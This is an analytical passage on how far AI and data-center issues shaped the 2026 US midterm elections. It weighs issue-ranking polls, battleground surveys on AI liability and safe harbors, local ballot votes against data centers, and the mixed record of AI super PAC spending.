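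The NBC News and exit poll results come from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine. Both results can be right, because a voter can call data centers a major factor and still put five other things ahead of them. Reason also argues, fairly, that 3% is a lot for an issue that nobody would have put first in 2024. But no question in the table was asked in both January and the autumn, so the table can't show how much attention to AI grew during the year.

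The largest survey of actual voters suggests that few consider AI the most important issue facing the country. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that the survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. All other issues shared the remaining three in ten.

### The battleground polls

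The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts from 17 to 21 January, and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races from 2 to 8 February. The states were Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Maine, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina and Ohio.

The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) found that 81% of voters in battleground House districts preferred mandatory guardrails and 8% preferred no regulation. In battleground Senate states, the split was 81% to 6%. The institute's national survey in June found a split of 78% to 8%, so battleground voters' views on this question were close to those of the country as a whole.

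Neither result measures an effect on votes. The House questionnaire has 28 questions, including how people voted in 2020 and 2024, but none about how they would vote in 2026, how much AI mattered to them or whether a candidate's position on it would sway them. For the Senate states, AIPI announced findings on voters' opinions about AI but none on how those opinions affect votes. The samples are also too small to show much about any single race, since the House poll averaged only 283 people per district.

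The House poll is more useful on liability. Respondents read that some policymakers wanted AI companies to be legally responsible when their models are "used to cause serious harm", such as a bioweapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. They also read that critics feared frivolous lawsuits and unfair punishment of developers for other people's misuse. Overall, 68% supported liability and 15% opposed it, with similar support among Democrats (74%) and Republicans (67%).

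The AI Policy Institute then asked the same people about a conditional safe harbor. The bill would reduce liability for companies that voluntarily ran safety tests before release and make companies that failed the tests easier to sue. Of the respondents, 58% supported it and 23% opposed it, with almost no difference between the parties. At least 26% must have supported both proposals (68 plus 58, minus 100).

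That result makes the 72% harder to interpret. Only 15% chose Statement B, which included safe harbors, in the February survey, but a majority here accepted a safe harbor that came with a test and a penalty for failing. The 58% may be somewhat high because the only objections respondents read were that the bill could slow American AI and help China. They did not read that an injured person might recover less money.

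### Forty-one local votes on data centers

Ballot measures provide better evidence of behavior, because people cast real votes on one issue without choosing a candidate. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. They approved 27 measures against them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that favored data centers, including four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

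Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a panel discussion that he saw little difference in the results between Democratic and Republican areas (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But the 41 contests are a poor sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and data center measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people.

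It is also unclear how much these votes were about AI. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points to utility costs and pollution. A factory that used as much power would raise the same concerns. Concern about AI's environmental impact had also grown. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, reported that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier.

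Some of the opposition to data centers seems to be about the technology itself. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told the panel that people in focus groups called data centers "soulless" and that some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. In AIPI's June survey, far fewer people wanted a local ban on data centers when the alternative included guardrails for the AI systems they house. If people had objected only to electricity and water use, rules for AI systems should have made little difference. Still, voting to keep a data center out of town is not the same as voting for safety tests.

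### Candidates, advertisements and AI money

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that anger over data centers helped them. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

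Democrats who won after campaigning on AI policy might have won anyway, because a Democrat who campaigned on almost anything had a good chance in 2026. According to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), most voters appeared exhausted and exasperated by President Trump. Bonatesta reports that by 5 November Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and Republicans had not added members in any chamber.

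Electricity prices connect the two explanations. Reason argues that data centers added to wider anger about the cost of living, the top concern in the NBC News poll. Some people who named living costs were no doubt thinking of their electricity bills. But in the AP survey, most voters were concerned about gas and grocery prices, which have little to do with AI.

Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, which left Democrats little to campaign on. The comparison is only a rough test of whether the issue won votes, since candidates who were already behind may have been more willing to try it.

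In an exit poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, an advocacy group, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). An advantage on an issue shows which party people prefer on it, but many of them would have voted for that party anyway.

The AI industry's election spending had poor results in competitive races. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, put $250 million of AI and cryptocurrency money into the midterms. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that their side lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. They never lost in safe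 seats, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI groups' biggest bet of the general election lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed. Public First, a rival group, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First had an interest in interpreting the results that way, and it also had AI money behind it. *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (The New York Times, 2026) describes its advertisements for AI regulation.

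The defeat of candidates backed by AI money does not show that voters rejected them because of it. Republicans lost competitive races across the country, including many without such backing, and White's totals combine AI and cryptocurrency money. The industry's opponents also lost at least one prominent race, when Bores failed to reach Congress. The results are clearer evidence that money could not rescue candidates in a bad year for their party. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the groups spending the money were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash.

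### Liability was not on the ballot

None of the 41 local measures dealt with harm caused by an AI system. The closest was in Perry, Ohio, where companies that want certain tax incentives for very large data centers must now give the community financial guarantees that protect it if a project goes wrong.

The polls of voters don't isolate liability either. Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. But a crackdown could mean lawsuits, taxes, safety tests or a halt to construction. The experts on the panel that Mills covered did raise liability. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, wanted product-liability rules for AI, and Persily thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with threats to human survival.

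Because voters rank AI low among issues, legislators will probably lose few votes whether they ignore the 72% or vote for a strict liability law. Organized groups, such as trial lawyers, parents and AI companies, may therefore matter more than general opinion.

A pollster could run an experiment to measure how much a candidate's position on AI liability affects voters' choices. Respondents would choose between two invented candidates with randomly assigned parties, economic policies and positions on AI liability. If candidates who favored strict liability won 52% of the choices and those who opposed it won 48%, favoring it rather than opposing it would add about four points to a candidate's support, other things equal. The pollster could then compare that effect with the effect of party.
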